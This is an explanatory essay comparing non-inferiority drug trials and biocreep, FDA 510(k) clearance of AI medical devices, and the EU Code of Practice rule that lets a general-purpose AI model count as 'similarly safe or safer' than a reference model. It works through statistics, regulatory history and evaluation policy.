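Choosing the margin starts with the current drug's advantage over a placebo in earlier trials. If the margin were larger than that advantage, a useless drug could pass. The FDA's guidance describes how the agency evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, against the older streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA used the more cautious 2.1 and required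 a new drug to keep at least half of it, so the margin was 1.05 points. Reteplase met this margin, and the FDA approved it.

No one in the reteplase trial received a placebo, so the conclusion depends on streptokinase still working as well as it had before. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It can fail if the patients are different or if other treatments have improved since.

Skipped doses and badly recorded results are also more dangerous in this kind of trial. They make the two drugs look more alike than they are, which helps a bad drug pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it would make a good drug fail. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

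### Why the losses can add up

If drug B is at least as good as drug A, and drug C is at least as good as drug B, then C is at least as good as A. This no longer holds once each comparison allows a margin. Let $q_0$ be the true success rate of the first drug and $q_i$ that of its $i$-th successor. If each drug is worse than the one before by less than $d$, then after $n$ steps all we know is that

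$$q_0-q_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_{i-1}-q_i)<nd$$

Suppose a company had tested the next heart-attack drug against reteplase, again with a margin of 1.05 points. The two losses could have added up to 2.1 points, the whole benefit that the FDA was confident streptokinase had. If each drug must instead keep at least half of the previous one's effect, the effect never reaches zero, but only an eighth of it may be left after three steps.

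For antibiotics, the FDA once suggested margins that widened as cure rates fell, from 10 percentage points for cure rates of 90 percent or more, to 15 points between 80 and 90 percent, and 20 points at 80 percent or below. A drug that cured 80 percent of patients could have passed a trial against one that cured 90 percent, and a drug that cured 60 percent could then have passed a trial against the second drug. D'Agostino and colleagues report that the FDA dropped this scale and became stricter about margins because it worried about such a decline.

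The limit of $nd$ is a worst case. A drug that is worse by the full margin has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing, but a drug that is worse by less can pass much more often. Suppose each trial is large enough to give an equally good drug a 90 percent chance of passing. By the usual normal approximation, a drug that is worse by a quarter of the margin then passes about 68 percent of the time. The chance that four such drugs in a row all pass, each compared with the one before, is $0.68^4$, or about 21 percent. The fourth drug is worse than the original by the full margin, so it would have had a 2.5 percent chance of passing if it had been tested directly against the original.

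The same arithmetic applies to chains of devices like the one behind DePuy's hip. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or heart valves from different makers often used relative margins above 1.5. At a margin of 1.5, a new stent could have a complication rate nearly 50% higher than the old one's and still count as non-inferior, and two such steps could more than double the original rate.

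### When drift appears in simulations

D'Agostino and colleagues used the name "biocreep" for the process in which a slightly inferior drug becomes the comparator for the next one, and so on until the latest drug is no better than a placebo. They called it a real possibility but "easy to address" if companies always compare a new drug with the best one available.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) tested the idea in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* by simulating series of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. Patients on the placebo suffered the outcome the drug was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. In each of the ten later trials, a new drug had to show that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect. If it passed and also looked better than the standard, it became the new standard.

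They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions and counted those in which an ineffective or harmful drug passed. They called a drug ineffective if the ratio had shrunk from 1.5 to 1.10 or less, and harmful if it was below 1. The table gives the highest rate they found under each condition.

| Condition | Series with an ineffective drug | Series with a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
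| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share who respond falls steadily, from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and the analysis treats the standard's estimated effect as exact | 48% | 36% |

Most settings produced much lower rates. When the new drugs were on average as good as the first one and varied little, no ineffective drug passed, even when fewer patients responded over time. Ineffective drugs passed more often when each new drug tended to be a little weaker than the standard drug at the time. In one such setting, an ineffective drug passed in 23 percent of series, compared with none when the typical new drug's effect stayed fixed. In both cases, the share of responders was falling and the analysis was correct.

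An early error can carry through the whole chain, because each drug's estimate builds on the earlier ones. In one setting, Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that series with an ineffective drug had usually started with an inflated result. The first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.9 in those series and 1.7 in the others, although the true ratio was no more than 1.5.

The rates were also low because the test was strict. By the paper's formula, a drug in the second trial of a series had to look about as good as the standard to pass, even in the largest trials, and clearly better in the smallest. In a trial that gives an equally good drug a 90 percent chance of passing, as in the antibiotic example, a drug can pass while looking worse by up to 40 percent of the margin. Effectiveness could therefore fall more in a real series of such trials than in the simulated ones.

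Everson-Stewart and Emerson also counted only drugs that had lost nearly all their benefit. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) defines biocreep more broadly, to include a meaningful loss of benefit. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe most fully, an ineffective drug passed in only 0.6 percent of the series, but about 5 percent of the approved drugs had less than half of the first drug's effect.

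### Whether it has happened

Members of Congress, including Edward Markey, asked the Government Accountability Office to look into the FDA's use of these trials. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new kinds of drug that companies submitted in fiscal 2002 to 2009. Of these, 43 included evidence from non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 mainly on that evidence, 12 of them for infections. The most common margin was 10 percent.

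GAO found "no evidence of biocreep" in these 18 approvals. But it acknowledged that without a placebo group no one can measure how far a drug's true effect has fallen, so the finding is about how companies designed the trials and the FDA reviewed them. Some of the comparison drugs had themselves been approved by comparison with another drug, so short chains did exist. FDA officials told GAO that companies would most likely keep using the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior, which would prevent long chains.

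Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, reached a less reassuring result. They used the margins and sizes of 174 real trials to calculate the probability that a treatment that passed was truly less effective than the old one. The median was 56 percent. This figure comes from a model and depends on their assumption that 69 percent of the treatments entering such trials were worse than the existing ones. If half were worse, an average of 36 percent of the treatments that passed would be worse.

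The second assumption seems closer to the truth. Gladstone and Vach cite two reviews of actual results, one of them their own, that found new treatments in non-inferiority trials were on average about as good as the old ones. If that is right, small gains and losses roughly cancel out across medicine. Drift would then be most likely in fields where companies have a reason to accept slightly weaker products.

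### Limiting the drift

The FDA's 2010 draft guidance adopted the advice to choose the most effective comparator. The advice is sensible, but the simulations suggest that it helps less than D'Agostino and colleagues had hoped. Everson-Stewart and Emerson compared two policies: always choosing the drug with the best estimated effect, and choosing the drug most likely to let an ineffective newcomer through. The error rates were nearly identical. The drug that looks best may do so only because its trial overestimated its effect by chance, and a company that wants an easy comparison can't tell which drugs' effects were overestimated either.

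Another remedy is to base the margin on the comparator's advantage over a placebo, as the FDA did for reteplase. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends this for fields with many similar products. The method works best when the comparator has been tested against a placebo in its own trials, because otherwise its advantage must be estimated from earlier comparisons.

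A common rule is that the new drug must preserve half of that advantage, but this can allow a large loss of effectiveness. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) gives the example of a drug that prevents 95 percent of HIV infections. Under the rule, a new drug that prevents just over 77.6 percent would be acceptable. Out of every 100 infections that would occur without treatment, about 22 would still occur with the new drug, compared with 5 with the old one.

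The most direct remedy is a fixed anchor: every new drug is compared with the same original one. If each drug truly meets the margin, the total loss can't exceed that single margin, however many drugs follow. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies the idea to shortening a course of treatment, by testing all the durations in one trial instead of cutting the course a little at a time and treating each shorter version as the new standard. In medicine, though, a fixed anchor becomes harder to keep over many years. Once a much better drug exists, doctors can't ethically give patients the old one, and the old placebo trials become less relevant as care improves.

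### A worked example with an AI model

The FDA's guidance covers only how well drugs work, but the arithmetic is the same when the quantity of concern is a danger that should not rise. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a test of 200 questions on a dangerous subject, and its reference model answers 40 percent correctly. A new model takes the same test. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

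$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.4\times0.6}{200}}\approx0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant only if it is more than 1.96 times as large, which is 9.6 points. The new model could score 49 percent, and the developer could still truthfully report "no significant difference".

The developer can detect a smaller difference by comparing the models question by question, since both will get many of the same questions right or wrong. Suppose they differ on 30 of the 200 questions, and each model is right on 15 of those. The standard error is then $\sqrt{30}/200$, or about 2.7 points, and a difference becomes significant at about 5.4 points.

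A non-inferiority test would instead require the developer to show that any rise in the score is smaller than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points. Even if the two models had the same score, the paired confidence interval would extend to 5.4 points, so the new model would fail. To pass with identical scores, the developer would need about 640 questions with pairing, or about 2,050 without it. A short test can therefore easily find "no significant difference" but can rarely show that the rise is small. The European Code of Practice for AI models allows a "negligible margin of error" in comparisons of test scores, so the size of the test matters there too.

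Now suppose the developer ignores the uncertainty, applies the 3-point allowance directly to the scores and compares each new model with the one before. Six successors could score 43, 46, 49, 52, 55 and 58 percent, and all would pass. A significance test on each unpaired comparison would do little better, since it has only about a 9 percent chance of detecting a true rise of 3 points. If the developer measured the same allowance from the first model, the limit would stay at 43 percent, so the first successor would pass and the second would fail.

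An AI developer can keep a fixed anchor more easily than a drug company, because it can store the old model and run it again without harming patients. But the developer must decide whether the anchor is the old model or the old score. Suppose better prompting methods appear and the first model now scores 46 percent. A successor that also scores 46 percent is no more capable than the first model, but it exceeds the original limit of 43 percent. If the developer approved the first model because it judged a score of 40 percent acceptable, it should keep the limit at 43 percent and review both models.

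## AI software cleared as a medical device

The FDA already applies the 510(k) rule to AI, mostly to software that helps doctors read medical images. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices after an update on September 4, 2026. The FDA authorized 42 of these devices between 1995 and 2015, and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), a law article, puts the share that came through 510(k) at 96 percent.

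The true number of devices is probably higher. The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries and classification codes for terms related to AI, so it can miss a device whose maker described it in other words.

### How AI can be equivalent to older technology

According to the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA can find a device with AI equivalent to one without it if both have the same intended use, the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device meets the other criteria for equivalence.

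Suppose a hospital uses software that calculates the volume of a patient's heart after a technician traces its outline on a scan. A new program uses a neural network to find the outline. With either program, the reviewer would ask how closely the result matches an expert's measurement. The network might fail in new ways, for example on scans from a machine whose scans weren't in its training data, but the reviewer can treat this as part of the same question about accuracy and ask for test results.

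*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices had a first-generation predicate without AI. In some chains of radiology and hematology devices, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001.

The law allows a new device to differ in design from its predicate if it is as safe and effective. Hugh Harvey therefore goes too far in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* (2023) when he argues that no two AI models can be equivalent because developers never produce the same code or train on the same data. His stronger point is that an AI model's performance varies from one hospital to another and can drift over time. A bone plate that passes a bending test in one laboratory will be just as strong elsewhere,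 but two AI programs with the same score in their makers' tests can perform differently at a hospital with other scanners or patients.

Kim thinks it was a mistake to treat AI as a device. He considers a trained model a statistical construct, unlike the physical objects Congress had in mind in 1976, and suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or through a new FDA center. He also describes an early failure of ordinary software in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients in the 1980s. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one.

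### What the public summaries leave out

The preprint *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) examined 98 radiology programs that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. Most were triage programs, which alert doctors to urgent scans. The others detected suspicious spots, helped to diagnose them, or did both.

To train such a program, a company usually needs people to mark what each image contains. The makers did not publish the instructions given to these people for any of the 98 programs, and they gave access to the training data for only one. For 56 programs, the researchers could not find out how the company had decided which answers were correct. For another 27, the company referred to experts without giving their qualifications. Companies used biopsy results as the standard for correct answers for only seven programs.

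These gaps make it hard to compare two programs by their published scores. If one finds 90 percent of the cancers confirmed by biopsy and another finds 90 percent of those marked by a radiologist, the first may be much better, because the radiologist will have missed some cancers.

Outsiders often can't tell what kind of model a device contains. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA plans to tag devices built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The agency's 2025 draft guidance also includes a sample public summary with a "model card", a short description of the model.

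The findings of Youssef and colleagues show that doctors, and competitors who want to cite a program as a predicate, have little information for judging how good it is. FDA reviewers see more, since the agency says its public records omit most of what companies submit, so the findings do not show that reviewers lacked this information.

### From bone fractures to breast cancer

Youssef and colleagues also traced the predicates of the 98 programs. OsteoDetect, which the FDA classified through De Novo in 2018, detects bone fractures. The maker of Transpara, a program that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, cited OsteoDetect as its predicate. The makers of eight programs for breast lesions then claimed equivalence to Transpara. In another chain, the maker of a program that finds heart disease on ultrasound cited one that finds breast lesions on ultrasound.

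Muehlematter and colleagues likewise found that the task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and considered this a safety concern. The FDA's category for programs such as Transpara is "radiological computer-assisted detection and diagnosis software", which doesn't specify a disease or body part. This wording is about as broad as the phrase about weak tissue that allowed companies to market hernia mesh for use in the pelvis.

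Whether a task has changed can depend on how broadly one describes it. All the triage programs descend from one made by Viz.ai, and Youssef and colleagues saw no mismatch among them. Harvey objects to the triage category because it groups software that looks for a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray with software that looks for a brain aneurysm on a CT scan.

Reviewers need results from tests on mammograms to know how many breast cancers Transpara misses, because they cannot learn this by comparing it with its predicate, a fracture detector. The predicate determines the program's route to market, but the evidence about safety has to come from tests of the program itself.

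### Clinical studies and recalls

Clinical evidence for AI devices is often thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public files on all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent), said they had done none for 218, and did not say either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing patient records or images, 41 followed patients forward without randomizing them, and 12 were randomized. The files did not give the design of the other 259. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results by age.

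Clinical performance usually means accuracy, but an accurate program may not improve patients' health. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers reported in August 2026 that companies had tested only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices for such an improvement.

Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, after a median of 1.2 years. The interval is short partly because most of the devices were too new to have been recalled after five or ten years. We can calculate recall rates for different groups from the counts Windecker and colleagues published.

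| Group | Devices | Recalled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study done | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices without a reported study were recalled about three times as often as the rest, but recall rates differ more between software and hardware. A scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a faulty cable. If makers of such machines also report fewer clinical studies, part of the link between missing studies and recalls is unrelated to AI. Muehlematter and colleagues thought only a few of the recalls they found might have affected the AI component.

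Later research suggests a larger role for the software in recalls. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events among 60 of them. MedTech Dive reported that about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization and that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. The strongest predictors of a recall were a lack of clinical validation and a publicly traded manufacturer. The second may reflect wider use, which brings more reports.

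Two further studies link recalls to clinical evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a cohort study from June 2026, found that missing information about clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a model that predicts recalls at the time of clearance. The number of patients in clinical trials was its most important variable. The model was trained on the same dataset that Lee and colleagues used, so it adds little support for their findings, although its developers present it as independent support.

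None of these studies can prove that a clinical trial would have prevented a recall, because a careful company may both run more trials and write better software. Still, a reviewer can easily see before clearance that a product has had no trial, and could reasonably ask for more evidence.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 a consultancy called Rubrum Advising asked the FDA, on behalf of the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, to let some companies skip the 510(k) for new products. The law allows the FDA to exempt a Class II device type if other controls can reasonably assure its safety and effectiveness, as Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) explains. The petition covered four types:

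- diagnostic software that assesses lesions suspected of being cancer
- image analyzers, which detect possible abnormalities
- triage software
- software that combines detection and diagnosis

Under the proposed exemption, a company with at least one cleared program of this kind could have launched a similar one without a new 510(k), according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In return, it would have had to monitor the new program after launch, tell users more about it and limit the sites that received it. The American College of Radiology (ACR) described the proposal to its members as premarket flexibility in exchange for monitoring.

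The petitioners argued that the United States had an "innovation gap" in radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. They reasoned that by meeting the FDA's requirements once, a company had shown it could develop such software properly. They also said radiologists would readily notice if a change made a program unsafe or ineffective, because they look at the same images.

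The petition offered monitoring as a replacement for 510(k) review. Data from daily use could reveal failures that a review would miss, because premarket studies often use old images from a few hospitals. But a company can also collect those data after a normal clearance.

The FDA published the petition on December 29 and received more than 45 comments by February 27, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) agreed that the petition identified real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

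On April 1 the FDA refused the exemption in a 16-page letter, which Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Its main reason was that a clearance is a finding about one device compared with one predicate, and "does not automatically translate" into a conclusion about how the company will develop the next device. The company may lack the skills for the new task or may not follow the same process again. It may also have acquired the first device from another company, and so have no experience with the process used to develop it.

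The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) submitted under one of the product codes for such software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies submitting them already had a similar program on the market. A hold is a request for more information, not a refusal, and the FDA gave figures for only one code. Even so, the records are direct evidence against the idea that experienced companies no longer need a review. They also count against Kim's description of the 510(k) as rubber-stamping for untested AI.

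The agency explained why skill at one task may not carry over to another. To build a program for a new disease, a company has to understand how doctors will use it, collect images from the right patients and choose a way to establish the correct diagnosis. Testing methods also depend on what the program does. A detection program has to find suspicious spots, while a diagnostic program scores a spot that the user has already selected.

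The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice errors. When a program marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer. If the program and the doctor both miss a cancer, no one may know until the disease has progressed. Finally, each company would have assessed the risk of its own program and decided what monitoring was enough, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate these plans.

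GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that 502 of the 740 companies with an AI device on the FDA's list had only one. The count includes devices outside the petition, but it suggests that many eligible companies would have qualified with experience of only one product.

The FDA told the petitioners that developing software for one disease may not prepare a company for another, yet it had accepted a fracture detector as the predicate for a breast cancer program. These positions are compatible only if a 510(k) decision depends mostly on the tests of the new program. If the FDA had granted the petition, it would no longer have checked those tests.

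### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of the petition's aims with a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, a company states which changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

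A predetermined change control plan lets a company make changes that the FDA has authorized in advance without a new submission. This suits AI because companies often retrain a model when they have more data. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had one.

Suppose a company is seeking clearance for a program that alerts radiologists to bleeding on brain scans. All the details here are invented. In its tests, the program found 276 of 300 bleeds, or 92 percent. The company wants to retrain it every year, so it submits this plan:

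- **Change:** retrain the same network on scans from more hospitals. The program will still look only for bleeding, and only in adults.
- **Test:** run the new version on 300 scans with bleeding and 300 without. Three specialists have labeled these scans, and the company never uses them for training.
- **Required result:** the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be at least 85 percent, both for the share of bleeds found and for the share of normal scans correctly passed over.

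If the new version finds a share $\hat p$ of the 300 bleeds, the lower end of the interval is approximately

$$\hat p-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{300}}$$

A version that finds 266 bleeds (85.1 percent) passes, but one that finds 265 (84.7 percent) fails, and the company may not release it under the plan. The company has to go back to the FDA if it wants the program to detect skull fractures or work on children, because the plan does not cover those changes.

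With a predicate, the standard can fall a little with each version, as in a series of non-inferiority trials, but under the plan it stays fixed. If the program lost three points a year, the version at 89 percent would pass and the one at 86 percent would fail, whatever the previous version had scored. The company also has to commit to the test and the pass mark before it knows the results, whereas in an ordinary 510(k) it can choose its predicate after the device is finished.

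However, if the FDA accepted a pass mark of 85 percent because an earlier program had achieved it, the plan prevents further decline but does not show that 85 percent is good enough for patients. The test can also become less reliable. A company that trains twenty versions and tries each on the same 300 scans may find one that passes by luck, and after some years the scans may no longer resemble those from newer machines. A good plan would limit the number of attempts and specify when the company must replace the scans.

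A change control plan also leaves the company to run the tests and judge the results itself, but the FDA has already reviewed the method and knows which device it applies to. Harrison.ai's proposal would have left the same work to the company, but for a new product and by a method the company had chosen.

### Devices with open-ended uses

A change control plan works best when a program has one narrow task, but newer models can do many. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports a 510(k) clearance for software that finds several kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, reportedly one of the first such products derived from a foundation model. If several companies build on the same foundation model, a flaw in that model could affect all their devices, even if no company cites another's device as a predicate. The FDA would then have to trace shared components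 as well as predicates.

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, is harder to fit into the pathway. A program that answers a patient's questions accepts almost any input, and its answers vary. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a conversation can move from giving information to telling the patient what to do, which makes it difficult to confine the product to its intended use. Without a clear intended use, a reviewer has no firm basis for choosing a predicate.

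The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices on August 18. It proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on how doctors train and qualify. A company would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm in clinical use that it performs as intended. This would be closer to an absolute assessment than to a comparison with an earlier product. But the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before these devices go on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward, as Harrison.ai had proposed for simpler software. The agency is taking comments until October 19, 2026.

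## The European Code of Practice and "similarly safe or safer" models

The FDA reviews AI only when a company sells it as a medical device or as part of one. For large general-purpose models, the European Union has a comparison rule in a code of practice that the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. The rule lets a developer skip some duties, such as outside testing, if its new model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one.

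### The Code and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms arising from what these models can do. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) offers one way to comply. It lists four risks that every developer following it must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

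Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so they have to show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

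*Frontier AI Auditing* says that following the Code gives a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code's objectives include a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer could therefore apply the comparison rule as written and still face questions from the Commission.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned independent external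 evaluations and monitoring after release. The comparison rule affects both duties.

### Which models can serve as a reference

Appendix 2 of the chapter calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". A model qualifies separately for each systemic risk, so a developer might use an old model as the reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The comparison is also between individual versions, and a model with internet access counts as a different version from the same model without it.

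A model can be a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before July 10, 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, with the result that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has received the developer's report on it.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
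- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The full assessment is the part of the Code most like a PMA. The developer identifies the model's risks, analyzes them with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The assessment is absolute rather than comparative, but the developer sets the standard. It must define and justify levels of capability or other criteria in its own safety framework, and leave a margin for error.

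Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models. The same applies to another company's model if the developer has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Few developers have this much information about a competitor's model. A device maker, by contrast, can cite a rival's device as a predicate without seeing the rival's files.

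### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The developer then compares the new model with the reference. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if all of the following are true:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
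- The developer knows of no difference, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges the test scores, the known differences and its knowledge of the reference model. If it knows little about the reference model or its measurements are unreliable, the margin should be wider. The Code does not give a figure for the margin.

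Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organization SaferAI, explains the rule's purpose in *The EU Code of Practice* by imagining that Anthropic trains all three sizes of its Claude models at once. Opus is the largest, Sonnet is in the middle and Haiku is the smallest. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, most of the work will be on Opus.

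This makes sense because smaller models of the same generation are usually less capable. If Opus cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, Haiku probably can't either. But Anthropic would still have to check the other conditions. A small model is cheap to run, so a criminal could use thousands of copies to send personalized scam messages, though each message might be less convincing than one from Opus. Samwald and colleagues list high-volume use among the possible sources of risk. Haiku might therefore be similarly safe with respect to biological weapons but not manipulation. If Anthropic gave Haiku a weaker filter to save money, that would also be a relevant difference.

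The AI Office must have received the report on Opus before Opus can serve as a reference, so in a joint release Anthropic would have to submit that report before relying on Opus for the other two models.

### The duties that fall away

Four parts of the chapter give relief to models that pass the comparison.

| Duty | Effect of similarly safe status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders test the model before release (Appendix 3.5) | Waived for the risk in question |
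| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5) | Waived for the risk in question |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, for the developer's most capable models (Measure 7.6) | Waived if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model report (Measure 10.2) | Waived |
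| Publish a summary of the safety framework (Measure 10.2) | Waived if all the developer's models are similarly safe |

The waiver for six-monthly updates applies only if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, but the waiver for public summaries of model reports does not repeat this condition. A literal reading might let a developer withhold the whole summary because its model resembles an earlier one in a single respect, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

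Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment before every release, with no exception for similarly safe models, although a developer need not repeat parts of the model's own earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The developer must still run its own tests, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a model report explaining how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions.

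The savings that the Code explicitly grants are thus smaller than Campos's description suggests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, rests on a more generous reading of the Code. It lets a developer run "lighter-touch" evaluations to confirm that a similarly safe model is within the established limits. Appendix 2 gives this reading some support, since it mentions "reductions" as well as exemptions, but the Code never specifies which internal tests a developer may cut.

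The loss of external testing probably matters most. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with good access to a model are less likely to miss dangerous capabilities, and their independence gives governments and customers more reason to trust the results. But developers often give them limited access, information and time. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. If evaluators do not have to test every small model in a family, they can spend longer on the largest. The exemption is harder to defend for a retrained flagship, because retraining can change a model's behavior in ways its developer did not expect.

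Commitment 6 contains a separate exemption from the duty to protect a model's parameters from theft. It applies if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The drafters presumably reasoned that a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible, so it can hold even if the downloadable model is dangerous. The comparison in Appendix 2, by contrast, requires the reference model to be acceptably safe.

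The security exemption does not specify which capabilities count. Suppose a model is weaker overall than one that anyone can download, but better at finding software flaws. A thief would then have good reason to steal it, so the developer should not rely on its lower average score to claim the exemption.

### The Code and 510(k) compared

The Code's drafters avoided some of the weaknesses of 510(k), but they gave the developer more control over the decision.

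| | 510(k) clearance | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, before the device goes on sale | The developer |
| What can be the reference | A lawfully marketed device, in most cases one that was itself cleared by comparison | A fully assessed model, or one sold before July 10, 2025 |
| What the finding covers | The whole device, for its intended use | One systemic risk |
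| Changes in technology | Allowed if they raise no different questions and the device is as safe and effective | Allowed if no material increase in risk is foreseeable |
| Length of the chain | Unlimited | Probably one link |
| If the reference proves unsafe | Existing clearances stand | The developer has six months to act |
| Public record | A summary or statement for each clearance | Possibly none |

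#### Models from before the Code

The exception for models already on sale resembles the one for devices from before 1976, and it covers some powerful models. On the day the Code came out, a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three can therefore serve as references without a full assessment under the Code if they meet the other two conditions.

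Many pre-1976 devices had been in clinical use for years, whereas Claude Opus 4 had been on sale for less than two months. But Anthropic had tested it and published the results. METR notes that Anthropic treated the model as possibly having reached a threshold for biological risk and added safeguards. A later model would need similarly strong safeguards to match it on that risk, since weaker ones would be a known difference between the two models.

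This exception will probably matter less over time. A new flagship that outscores every model from mid-2025 cannot use one of them as its reference, though a small, cheap new model may still be able to.

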